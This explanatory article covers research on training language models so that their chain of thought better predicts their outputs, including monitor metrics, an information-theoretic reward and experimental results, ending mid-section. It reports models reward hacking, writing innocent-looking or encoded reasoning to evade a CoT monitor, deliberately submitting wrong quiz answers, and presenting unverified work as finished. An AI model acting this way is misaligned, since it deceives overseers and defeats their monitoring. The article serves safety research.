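# Post-training language models to make their chain of thought easier to monitor

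## Reading a model's reasoning to predict what it will do

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can have a second model read that reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task or a decision to hide a fault from the user. This works only if the reasoning helps predict what the model will do, and several common training methods make it less predictive. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proposed an extra training stage to make it more predictive.

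The paper appeared in October 2026. Usman Anwar, of the University of Cambridge, did the work while at Qualcomm AI Research, the chip company's research arm, where Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos also work. The fourth author, David Krueger, is at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Bakker and Anwar (2026) posted the results on the forum LessWrong under the same title on 3 December.

They report that the added training stage restored "most or all of the lost monitorability" in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through other training. That wording overstates the recovery in one of the three experiments, where several tests regained less than half of what was lost. The stage also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models without such damage. The training signal comes from the model's own probabilities, so the method needs no human labels or verdicts from a monitor.

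### Chains of thought and the monitors that read them

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text it writes before its final output, which may be an answer, a program or an action, such as a command that deletes a file. Older models wrote a CoT when a user asked them to think step by step. "Reasoning models" are trained to write long CoTs.

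*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. The first is necessity. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token's computation passes through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even on tasks they could do silently. Propensity is the weaker reason, since a model could stop doing so. Necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. A person may be unable to understand it, and the incriminating part may be elsewhere.

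Developers usually reward only the final answer when they train reasoning models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the resulting reasoning to private thought, because the model isn't penalised for what it writes there and training favours whatever thinking helps it reach a good answer. Training has therefore put little pressure on models to hide a plan to exploit a flaw in their tests, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting one.

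A CoT monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads a model's CoT and predicts some property of the model's output or action. If the monitor flags a problem, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that monitors with access to the CoT outperform those that see only actions, and that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor.

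Monitorability makes it possible to predict what a model will do from its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) takes its definition from Guan and colleagues: "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word similarly broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), where the evidence can include actions, outputs and anything else available. Here the evidence is mainly the chain of thought.

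Faithfulness is a stricter requirement, because a faithful CoT reports fully and accurately what caused the output. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient describes symptoms and suggests a diagnosis, and the monitor has to judge from the CoT whether the suggestion influenced the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often mentioned the patient's diagnosis and then presented its own conclusion as if it followed from the clinical evidence alone. A reader can easily tell from such a CoT which diagnosis is coming, but the CoT is much less helpful for judging whether the patient swayed the model. Because the same text can be monitorable for one property and nearly useless for another, anyone who claims that a model "is monitorable" needs to specify the property.

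Anwar and colleagues aim for monitorability, not full faithfulness. They argue that CoT monitoring has a mixed record because training shapes the CoT to help produce a high-reward output, while a monitor uses it to predict some property of that output. Ordinary training does nothing to preserve details that only the monitor needs. For example, if a developer rewards short reasoning, the model can drop a step that it no longer has to write down but that a reader would need to follow the argument.

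### Policies, rollouts and GRPO

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then post-train it to shape its behaviour. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, some procedure scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers in this field call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one sampled CoT and the output that follows it.

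The most important reinforcement learning method here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times, and the two attempts that pass the tests receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25. Training raises the probability of the two successes, which score well above the average, and lowers that of the six failures, which score slightly below it. If all eight had passed, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

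Anwar and colleagues also use the group of CoTs for the same prompt to compute their reward, which is based on whether an output is more probable after its own CoT than after the others.

### Counting hits and false alarms

To test a monitor, experimenters need rollouts whose true status they know. For example, they might have 100 coding rollouts, 20 of which are reward hacks, meaning the code earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The monitor might flag 15 of the 20 hacks and 8 of the other 80 rollouts.

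- Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases the monitor catches: 15/20, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake: 8/80, or 10%.
- Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two groups. The monitor is right on 75% of the hacks and 90% of the rest, which gives 82.5%.

Plain accuracy would be 87%, since the monitor gets 15 + 72 of the 100 cases right. But a monitor that never flags anything would miss every hack and still score 80% on this set. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss, so researchers prefer balanced accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

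Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as misbehaviour gets rarer. In 10,000 rollouts with only 100 hacks, the same monitor would catch 75 hacks and raise 990 false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of each flag. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful when the developer can easily have the model try again.

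Recall can also be misleading when an experiment changes the model itself. It covers only the bad cases that still occur, so if training removes the ones that are easy to detect, recall can fall even though the model has become safer.

### Mutual information between reasoning and output

All these rates need a named misbehaviour and a set of labels. One attraction of reading a CoT is that it may reveal a problem nobody thought to look for, and nobody can prepare labels for that. Anwar and colleagues therefore wanted a quantity that measures how informative a CoT is without fixing the question in advance. They chose conditional mutual information. With $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the CoT and $O$ for the output, it is

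$$I(O;Z\mid X) = H(O\mid X) - H(O\mid X,Z).$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the output after reading only the prompt, and the second is their uncertainty after also reading the CoT. The difference is how much the CoT reduces that uncertainty. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, almost every rollout gives the same output, so there is little uncertainty to remove and even an excellent CoT scores close to zero.

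The paper illustrates the idea with a toy case that uses a single coding prompt. Each CoT either looks benign or states a plan to hack the tests, and each program either solves the task or hacks the tests. Each cell below gives the probability of one combination. In the first table, all four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code solves the task | Code hacks the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CoT looks benign | 1/4 | 1/4 |
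| CoT states a hacking plan | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Before reading the CoT, an observer faces even odds that the code is a hack, which is one bit of uncertainty. The odds are still even after reading either kind of CoT, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the second table, all the probability is on the diagonal.

| | Code solves the task | Code hacks the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CoT looks benign | 1/2 | 0 |
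| CoT states a hacking plan | 0 | 1/2 |

The observer starts from the same even odds, but now the CoT removes all uncertainty about the kind of program, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Between these two cases, mutual information does not rise linearly with how often the CoT matches the code. If they matched four times out of five, with both kinds of program equally common, the mutual information would be only about 0.28 bits.

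Swapping the entries of the second table makes every benign-looking CoT precede a hack and every stated hacking plan precede honest code. Mutual information, which measures how strongly two things depend on each other, is also exactly 1 bit for this anti-diagonal table. Yet a monitor that took the words at face value would be wrong every time, with 0% recall and a 100% false-positive rate. Because mutual information doesn't depend on what the words mean, a model could in principle raise it by developing a private code between its reasoning and its outputs. The paper's training objective includes a constraint to discourage this.

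*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that non-zero mutual information is necessary for monitorability but not sufficient. In practice, a monitor may be unable to extract the information in the chain of thought, or may extract it and still judge it badly.

Suppose the model in the toy case hacks on every rollout and openly says so each time. The mutual information between the two yes-or-no summaries is then zero because the outcome never varies, yet any monitor would catch every hack. The actual training objective partly avoids this problem because it scores the full text of the CoT and the output, and two hacks can differ in ways that are predictable from the CoT.

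### When the reasoning points one way and the output goes another

Anwar and colleagues collected published cases in which a model's visible reasoning supports one outcome but the model produces another. One case occurred during the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes it in the model's system card, a published report on the model's testing (February 2026). While solving for the area of a triangle, the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48. It wrote about the mismatch in agitated capital letters, then derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer.

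A wrong label caused this behaviour by giving the model more reward during training for answering 48. Anthropic's analysis of the network's internals suggests that the model had memorised that answer, because a component associated with saying "48" was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anwar and colleagues call the behaviour rare in ordinary pilot use, whereas Anthropic says it did not observe distressed behaviour of this kind there.

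This case is a milder failure of monitoring than it first looks. Shortly before the end, the model writes in its reasoning that it is going to type 48. A monitor that read that far could have predicted the output. The arithmetic doesn't show where the answer came from, so the example is stronger evidence against faithfulness than against monitorability.

A case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) is more worrying for CoT monitoring. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks that they could not complete because the necessary tools did not work. In the cases its monitor missed, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its CoT that the tools were unavailable. It then often treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds or planned to disclose the problem. Its final response could still present unverified work as completed. A monitor that reads only the CoT cannot detect this, because the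 dishonesty first appears in the response. The older GPT-5.5 was easier to catch because it more often wrote outright in its CoT that it would answer as though the changes had been applied.

The same system card has an example of the recall trap. OpenAI tested whether the model promised to keep working in the background after the conversation, which it could not do. Sol made such promises much less often than GPT-5.5, and its monitorability score on this test fell. In the few remaining cases, its reasoning often included a plan to avoid the promise, but its answer made a subtle one anyway. Each estimate is based on only two to five such responses, and OpenAI calls the apparent decline highly uncertain.

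In a third case, from 2025 tests by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's o3 model solved all ten quiz questions correctly in its CoT. It then submitted only five answers, two of which it had changed to wrong ones. This version had already undergone training meant to reduce such covert behaviour.

Anwar and colleagues picked these cases to show that the problem exists, so the cases don't show how common it is. On average across OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were about equally monitorable, and monitors that could read the CoT did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions.

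### Useful but fragile

Most later work starts from the view Korbak and colleagues set out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which first appeared on 15 July 2025 with 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI. They argue that CoT monitoring is imperfect and will miss some misbehaviour, but is promising enough to deserve investment alongside other safety methods. They add that it could disappear, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it.

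They describe four ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's CoT. With much more reinforcement learning on final answers, the CoT may drift away from readable English, because the reward doesn't depend on readability. Developers may also reward the CoT directly, for example for being short or inoffensive, which teaches the model to write reasoning that looks good. Training the answer to please a reader may have a similar effect on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Finally, new architectures may let models do long reasoning in their internal numerical states without writing any of it down.

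They recommend that developers build good evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh those results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability drops during training, or accept a small drop if the model's behaviour improves greatly. The authors take no position on whether companies should show the CoT to users. Showing it would let outsiders report problems, but it would also tempt companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

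Later evidence has supported the worry about fragility. In September 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text. In November, OpenAI, whose chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper, published a study of two indirect indicators: how well models reason without a CoT and how well they can control what they write in one. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for AISI, reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than its team had expected.

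Korbak and colleagues' advice is mostly about avoiding damage to monitorability, though they warn that a firm commitment to keep the CoT exactly as it is could rule out better safety methods. Anwar and colleagues want developers to train for monitorability, as they already train for good behaviour. They apply a reward directly to the CoT, which is one of the four dangers on the 2025 list. Their defence is that the reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the model's own output, and that training involves no monitor that the model could learn to evade.

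## Rewarding informative reasoning during task training

Anwar, Bakker and Louizos tried mutual information as an extra reward while a model was still learning its task, before they proposed a separate training stage. They first presented the idea in a 2025 workshop paper, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*. They released the full version, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, in February 2026 and revised it in October.

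In this earlier work, the model earned reward during training when a monitor judged its reasoning honest. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour, and the researchers wanted to know whether also rewarding informative reasoning at the same time would prevent that.

### How much the reasoning can help a perfect monitor

The theory starts with a monitor that makes no avoidable mistakes. Let $Y$ be the property it looks for, such as whether a program is a hack. $Y$ may depend only on the prompt $X$ and the output $O$, which leaves out properties of the thinking itself, such as whether the model suspects a test. A perfect CoT monitor knows how likely each output is after a given CoT $Z$, and which outputs have the property. It adds up the probabilities and picks the likelier label. A perfect prompt-only monitor does the same without the CoT. The difference in their accuracy, $\delta$,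 satisfies

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

Here $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is how much information the CoT adds about the property beyond the prompt, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The lower limit holds because a perfect monitor can always ignore the CoT. The upper limit comes from bounding how much the highest label probability can rise when the monitor reads a CoT. This increase can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes in all the label probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaged over prompts and CoTs, this divergence equals $I(Y;Z\mid X)$. Moving the average inside the square root can only loosen the bound.

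Suppose the CoT carries 0.02 nats of information about whether the code is a hack. The gain in accuracy is then at most √0.04 = 0.2, so a perfect monitor that scores 70% from the prompt alone could reach at most 90%. The bound reaches 1 at 0.5 nats and is useless above that, since accuracy can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. For a yes-or-no property, it stops being useful at 0.125 nats, where it reaches 0.5. The gain can't exceed 0.5 in that case because the best guess from the prompt is already right at least half the time.

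The actual gain can be far below the bound. In the toy case where the CoT matches the code four times out of five, the CoT carries about 0.19 nats of information. The bound allows a gain of 0.62, but accuracy rises by only 0.3, from 50% to 80%. The gain can be zero even when the CoT is informative. If 10% of programs are hacks and reading the CoT changes that probability to 5% or 15%, "no hack" is still the best guess in both cases.

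The paper also calculates the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, the minimum is 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

### Why informative reasoning is not enough

The reward targets information about the whole output, not about one chosen property. The two quantities are related by

$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(O;Z\mid X) - I(O;Z\mid Y,X).$$

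Here $I(O;Z\mid X)$ is all the information the CoT gives about the output, and $I(O;Z\mid Y,X)$ is the information it gives about the rest of the output once the reader knows the property. The difference is the information the CoT gives about the property. None of these quantities can be negative, so a CoT that gives no information about the output gives none about any property of it. Informative reasoning is therefore necessary for CoT monitoring, because without it even a perfect monitor gains nothing by reading the CoT.

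Informative reasoning isn't sufficient for monitoring, because all the information may be irrelevant to what the monitor needs to detect. For example, a CoT that mentions a loop and names every variable narrows down the program considerably, but it may not indicate whether the program works only on the tests the model has seen.

If training adds text to a CoT without deleting any, a perfect monitor's probability estimates can't get worse for any property of the output, and they improve for at least one property if the new text is informative. But real training can also delete text, and the property that improves may not be the one the developer cares about. Details are also harder to monitor than plans. For example, a CoT can describe a correct recursive algorithm while the program crashes because it copies a large matrix at every call. The model doesn't decide to copy the matrix until it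 writes the code.

### Two kinds of error in real monitors

A real monitor may fail to predict which outputs will follow a CoT, which the researchers call the information gap. It may also misjudge whether a given output has the property, which they call elicitation error. Suppose a model writes that it will "return the right tuple for each input" and then hardcodes the test answers. A monitor with a large information gap doesn't predict the hardcoding, while one with a large elicitation error predicts the exact program but doesn't count it as a hack.

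Both errors are average KL divergences. If they add up to $\epsilon$, the real monitor's accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the perfect monitor's. The researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger one for now, and clearer instructions to the monitor can often reduce it. The information gap would matter more if models became good at steganography (hiding information in ordinary-looking text).

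In that case a model could be its own best interpreter. A copy of the model assigns exactly the right probabilities to what the model will write after any CoT, so its information gap is zero by construction. This agrees with Stickland and Korbak (2025), who found that a model trained to write hidden reasoning was its own best monitor. Elicitation error remains, since the copy may still misjudge or misreport the output it predicts.

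The theory also explains why real CoT monitors sometimes outperform monitors that see the output. A perfect output monitor can never do worse than a perfect CoT monitor, because the monitored property depends on the output. But a CoT can state plainly what a weak monitor would struggle to work out from code.

### Three tasks with a loophole

The researchers tested the reward on three tasks in which a model could score well without doing the work.

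- **MBPP** is a set of 974 short Python problems, each with three tests. The prompt shows two of them, and code that passes those two earns the task reward. The third test stays hidden, so a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden one counts as a hack.
- **BigMath** is a collection of maths problems, of which the researchers kept about 62,000 hard ones. Their answer checker had a deliberate flaw and accepted any negative number as correct.
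- **Lean4** asks the model to translate a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The translation earns the reward if it compiles, even if it is a trivial statement that has nothing to do with the original. A separate language model judges whether the translation is faithful, but its verdict doesn't enter the task reward.

The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Another Qwen2.5 model of the same size served as the monitor and saw the prompt and the CoT but not the output. To make hacking easy for the models to discover, the researchers first fine-tuned the MBPP model on examples of test-hacking code, and they added a hint to the BigMath system prompt that negative answers receive a higher reward.

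The researchers trained models using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and compared several rewards. One version rewarded only the task, another added a reward for passing the monitor, and a third also added the MI reward, computed within each group from the model's own probabilities. A label-based version replaced the MI reward with a reward for monitor verdicts that matched the truth. For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the true check, such as all three MBPP tests.

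### Fewer hacks

The table gives the share of outputs that were hacks and the share that were truly correct at the end of training, averaged over three runs for MBPP and BigMath and two for Lean4.

| Reward | MBPP: hacks | MBPP: correct | BigMath: hacks | BigMath: correct | Lean4: hacks | Lean4: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 99.1% | 0.6% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Task + monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
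| Task + monitor + MI | 11.9% | 71.2% | 1.3% | 19.0% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Task + monitor + labels | 5.5% | 79.3% | 0.7% | 25.6% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| True check | 7.0% | 78.3% | 2.6% | 23.6% | 7.2% | 34.1% |

With the monitor reward alone, the MBPP model hacked less for about 400 steps. It then learned to write innocent-looking reasoning above hardcoded programs and went back to hacking. In one BigMath example, the model worked out the correct answer, 285714, but submitted −285714, apparently because a negative number was sure to pass.

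On BigMath and Lean4, the reasoning became misleading even when the model was rewarded for the task alone. The monitor was right on only 32% of BigMath rollouts and 16% of Lean4 rollouts, although fooling it earned no reward. On MBPP, the task-only model usually revealed its hacks in its reasoning, and the monitor was right 92% of the time. Keeping the monitor out of training therefore removes one cause of obfuscation but not all of them.

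The MI reward probably works by discouraging the model from hiding hacks behind generic, innocent-looking reasoning. Such reasoning does little to predict the particular program, so it tends to lose the MI reward, and a CoT that reveals the hack already loses the monitor reward. Honest code with an honest explanation can earn all three rewards, and the model was capable of writing both on MBPP.

This model solved 68.4% of MBPP problems without a CoT and 69.4% with one, so the CoT hardly helps it there. The reward can therefore make reasoning informative even where the model doesn't need to reason in writing.

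### Not clearly better detection

The paper reports that the MI reward keeps monitor accuracy high, but this is weak evidence that hacks became easier to detect, because a monitor that never flags anything also has high accuracy when hacks are rare. The next table gives the monitor's accuracy, with the accuracy of a never-flagging monitor in brackets.

| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
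| Task + monitor | 28.5% (28.0%) | 6.4% (3.1%) | 0.8% (1.6%) |
| Task + monitor + MI | 88.9% (88.1%) | 94.3% (98.7%) | 51.2% (74.3%) |
| Task + monitor + labels | 94.4% (94.5%) | 94.4% (99.4%) | 80.8% (93.7%) |

On MBPP, the monitor's accuracy rose by 60 points, almost exactly as much as it would have for a monitor that flags nothing. Its final accuracy is compatible with recall anywhere from about 7% to 100%, depending on the number of false alarms. On Lean4, the monitor did much worse than one that flags nothing.

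Models trained with the MI reward disclosed hardcoding in some rollouts but not in others. On an MBPP problem that requires finding whole numbers that satisfy an equation, one model wrote that it would "just hardcode the solutions", and the monitor caught it. In another rollout, a model wrote about the extended Euclidean algorithm, a genuine method for the problem, but then produced the same hardcoded program, and the monitor missed it.

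Coverage scores are better evidence. A separate language model scored from 0 to 4 whether the CoTs contain all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Adding the MI reward to the monitor reward raised coverage from 1.7 to 2.6 on MBPP and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean4, but left it at 3.3 on BigMath. Legibility was above 3.9 under every reward, including those that produced almost nothing but hacks, so legible reasoning is not evidence of honest reasoning. Part of the coverage gain may come from the change in behaviour, since a genuine solution is easier to explain in full than a concealed hack.

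The results also show why mutual information isn't sufficient for monitorability. On Lean4, estimated mutual information was 0.059 nats with the MI reward, about three times the 0.018 nats with the label-based reward, yet the monitor was right far less often. During training with the monitor reward, mutual information and monitor accuracy fell together on MBPP and BigMath, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. With the MI reward, the correlations dropped to 0.35 and 0.04. The researchers take this as a sign that the reward protects the CoT from monitor pressure. The weaker correlations also mean that a developer who trains on mutual information can't rely on it to measure monitorability.

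### Other models and the cost of tuning

Hacking also fell in other models. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, ended Lean4 training with 97.6% hacks under the monitor reward and 18.4% with the MI reward added. Adding the MI reward also raised its share of truly correct outputs from 0.6% to 15.2%, compared with 23.2% when it was trained on the true check.

They also tried Llama-3.1-8B as a different monitor on BigMath and told it exactly how a model could exploit the answer checker. This helped, and two of three runs with the monitor reward alone stayed mostly honest. In the third, the model learned to evade the monitor and hacked on nearly every problem. With the MI reward, hacking stayed near zero.

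The mutual information reward has a multiplier and a cap that need careful tuning, and suitable values differ between models; the mutual information estimates for one DeepSeek model were almost a hundred times smaller than for Qwen. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept hacking when the cap was too low, and it wrote very short reasoning and often produced no usable code when the cap was too high. The reward uses no labels, but a developer who chooses its settings by looking at hacking rates needs some way to recognise hacks.

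### Rewarding correct verdicts

The label-based reward did better than the MI reward on nearly every measure. The difference was largest on Lean4, where the hack rate was 6.3% with the label-based reward and 25.8% with the MI reward. The label-based reward also led to more correct answers on all three tasks.

The label-based reward requires the developer to know whether each rollout is a hack, in order to check the monitor's verdict. A developer who knows this could usually train on the true check instead, which worked about as well in these experiments. The label-based reward is therefore more useful as a point of comparison than as a training method. The MI reward came reasonably close to it on MBPP and BigMath without knowing which rollouts were hacks.

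Matt MacDermott and colleagues also tried rewarding monitor accuracy in *Reasoning under pressure* (2025), with less success. Anwar and colleagues report that this produced only "limited and inconsistent gains", and suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the label-based reward also depends on whether a yes-or-no verdict is right, and it worked well on all three tasks. The accompanying monitor reward may explain this success. The combined reward is highest when the monitor correctly calls a rollout honest, which a model can achieve by giving up hacking. The monitor's accuracy then rises even if it gets no better at spotting hacks. The success of the label-based reward is therefore not strong evidence that rewarding correct verdicts makes reasoning more informative.

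### When the model is paid to mislead the monitor

In all three tasks, a model could earn every reward through honest work, but the researchers also built a task where this was impossible. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve simple equations, such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and earned extra reward when the monitor predicted that its answer would be wrong.

Without the MI reward, the model learned to do steps without writing them in its CoT. The monitor rejected almost every CoT, but the model still got about 60% of the answers right. When it was rewarded only for solving the equations, it got nearly 100% right.

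The researchers then added the MI reward and ran the training five times. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor, wrote out its steps and solved almost every problem. In three runs, it partly succeeded at both aims, sometimes by writing what looked like a deliberate mistake and then not using it in the final answer. For example, it wrote a square root where the equation needed a division but still gave the right number.

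In the fifth run, the monitor had instructions to accept incomplete reasoning, so leaving out steps no longer worked well against it. The model disguised its reasoning heavily instead. For the equation 93u − 100 = 8735, it wrote in Korean about the cost of travelling between cities and then gave the correct answer, 95. This run had by far the highest mutual information, and the monitor rejected nearly all of its CoTs, but the model's accuracy on the equations collapsed.

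Results differed for a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. With the ordinary monitor instructions, the MI reward helped somewhat, but the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of CoTs. When the monitor was instructed to accept incomplete reasoning, the MI reward almost completely restored its accuracy.

The fifth run shows the weakness of scoring a CoT by the model's own probabilities. Reasoning that only the model can decode gets as much reward as reasoning anyone can follow. The researchers suggest using another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, so that reasoning in a private code would get little reward. They did not test this, and they expect it to make the reward harder to estimate and to train on.

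## The training objective and its constraint

In the earlier experiments, the mutual information (MI) reward accompanied a task reward and a monitor reward while the model was still learning its task. Monitorability post-training happens after the model's other training is finished, so Anwar and colleagues dropped the task and monitor rewards and kept the MI reward, which the model earns for reasoning that predicts its own output. On the coding task, they also kept a reward for correct formatting so that the reasoning and the code stayed in separate places.

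Without a task reward, training could make a model more predictable but worse at its tasks. The researchers therefore limited how much training could change the outputs that follow a given CoT. They also changed the reward to concentrate on the least informative CoTs.

### Reasoning learned for one purpose and used for another

The method starts from research on neural networks' internal representations. A network learning a task develops intermediate results that help it do the task. For example, a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, builds and refines a plan internally, although its training algorithm includes no planning step. Anwar and colleagues treat the CoT as another intermediate result, written in ordinary language. Because people can read it, they may mistake it for a complete account of the computation.

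A model learns to write a CoT that helps it produce a high-reward output, and a monitor then uses that CoT to predict some property of the output. Machine learning researchers call this transfer, where a representation learned for a source task is used for a different target task. Amir Zamir and colleagues (2018) studied 26 visual tasks and found large differences in how well the representation from one task worked for another. Success depended on whether the representation had kept the necessary information in a form that a small network could extract. Anwar and colleagues explain the mixed record of CoT monitoring in the same way.

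This explanation accounts for past results better than it predicts new ones, because a developer can't use it to determine in advance which information a particular training run will discard. But it does suggest a remedy. When the target task is unknown, researchers in this area usually try to preserve as much information as possible about the object of interest, which for most monitors is the model's output.

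### Three aims

They set three aims for the added training stage:

- Robust improvement: monitorability should rise even for the least monitorable rollouts, not only on average.
- Behavioural conservatism: the model should keep its useful abilities and avoid arbitrary changes in behaviour, but it may move away from undesirable behaviour.
- Non-manipulability: the model should not get better at manipulating its CoT. For example, it should not learn to write reasoning that looks open while remaining able to hide its reasoning selectively.

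The researchers built the first two aims into the objective. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee non-manipulability. Leaving the monitor out of training should still help, because it avoids what Anwar and colleagues, writing on LessWrong, call "training against the monitor". This removes one incentive to learn concealment. The model's ability to conceal could still change, so the researchers measured it separately in the compression experiment.

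### How the reward works

For each prompt, the model writes a group of $n$ rollouts. It then computes how probable each output would have been after every CoT in the group. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of output $i$ after CoT $k$, and let $\bar p_i$ be the average of these probabilities over the group's $n$ CoTs. The reward for rollout $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\ln p_{ii} - \ln \bar p_i}{L_i}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. The first term in the numerator is the log-probability of the output given its own CoT. The second is the log of the output's average probability across all the CoTs in the group.

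Suppose a group has four CoTs, and the first one led to a program. The probability of that program is 0.8 given the first CoT, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before division by length is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the program is 20 tokens long, the final reward is about 0.049.

The reward measures how well an output identifies the CoT it came from. If the four CoTs were shuffled, a random guess at which one produced the program would be right a quarter of the time. Given the probabilities above, the first CoT is the source with probability 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, which is 8/3 times chance. The natural logarithm of 8/3 is again 0.98. A probability of 1 would be four times chance, so the reward for a group of four can't exceed ln 4, about 1.39, before division by length. The experiments used larger groups, such as 8 rollouts per prompt on the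 coding task and 16 in the customer-support test, which raise this limit to 2.08 and 2.77.

The reward can also be negative. If the same program had come from the second CoT, which gives it a probability of 0.1, the reward would be ln(0.1/0.3), or about −1.10. A model can get a negative reward when it describes a general algorithm and then writes a program that hardcodes the test answers, if other CoTs in the group make that program more likely. The reward is zero when all the CoTs make an output equally probable, as happens on easy questions where every rollout gives the same answer.

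The reward, averaged over many rollouts and before division by length, gives a lower bound on the mutual information between CoT and output. The reward is a version of InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues (2018) introduced for learning representations by distinguishing matching pairs from mismatched ones. The bound is loose when CoTs are very informative, because it can't exceed $\ln n$ nats for a group of $n$.

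Dividing by length removes an incentive to write long outputs. Each additional token can give more evidence about which CoT an output came from, so a longer output could otherwise earn more reward. It also creates a weaker incentive to write short ones, because when two outputs identify their CoTs equally well, the shorter one now scores higher.

GRPO already samples several rollouts per prompt, so the reward requires almost no extra sampling. It does require extra scoring, since a group of 16 rollouts has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of CoTs and outputs. But scoring existing text is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

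### Concentrating on the least informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues use a lower-tail objective, which averages only the lowest 75% of the rewards ($\alpha = 0.75$). It adapts conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes of an investment. If the objective averaged all the rewards, a model could raise that average by making already informative CoTs even more informative, while leaving unchanged the few opaque ones, which may be the ones that hide a hack.

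In practice, the method caps the rewards in each group at the 75% quantile and then standardises them, so that every group has the same average and spread. Ignoring the division by length, suppose eight outputs of equal length have rewards of −0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The 75% quantile is 1.3, so the two highest rewards both become 1.3. Those two outputs are still above the group's average, so training still makes them more likely, but it no longer favours the one with 2.0 over the one with 1.6. The differences among the other six still affect training.

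This concentration is mild because three quarters of the rewards stay uncapped. It also works within each prompt, so the weakest CoTs for that prompt get more weight, but a prompt whose CoTs are all uninformative gets no extra weight. The compression experiment compares this objective with one that uses the plain average.

Standardising the rewards should also reduce the tuning needed for each model. In the earlier work, the reward had a multiplier and a cap that had to be tuned separately for each one. Standardised rewards have the same scale whatever the size of a model's raw MI estimates, though a developer still has to choose $\alpha$ and how much the outputs may change.

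### Limiting what can follow a given chain of thought

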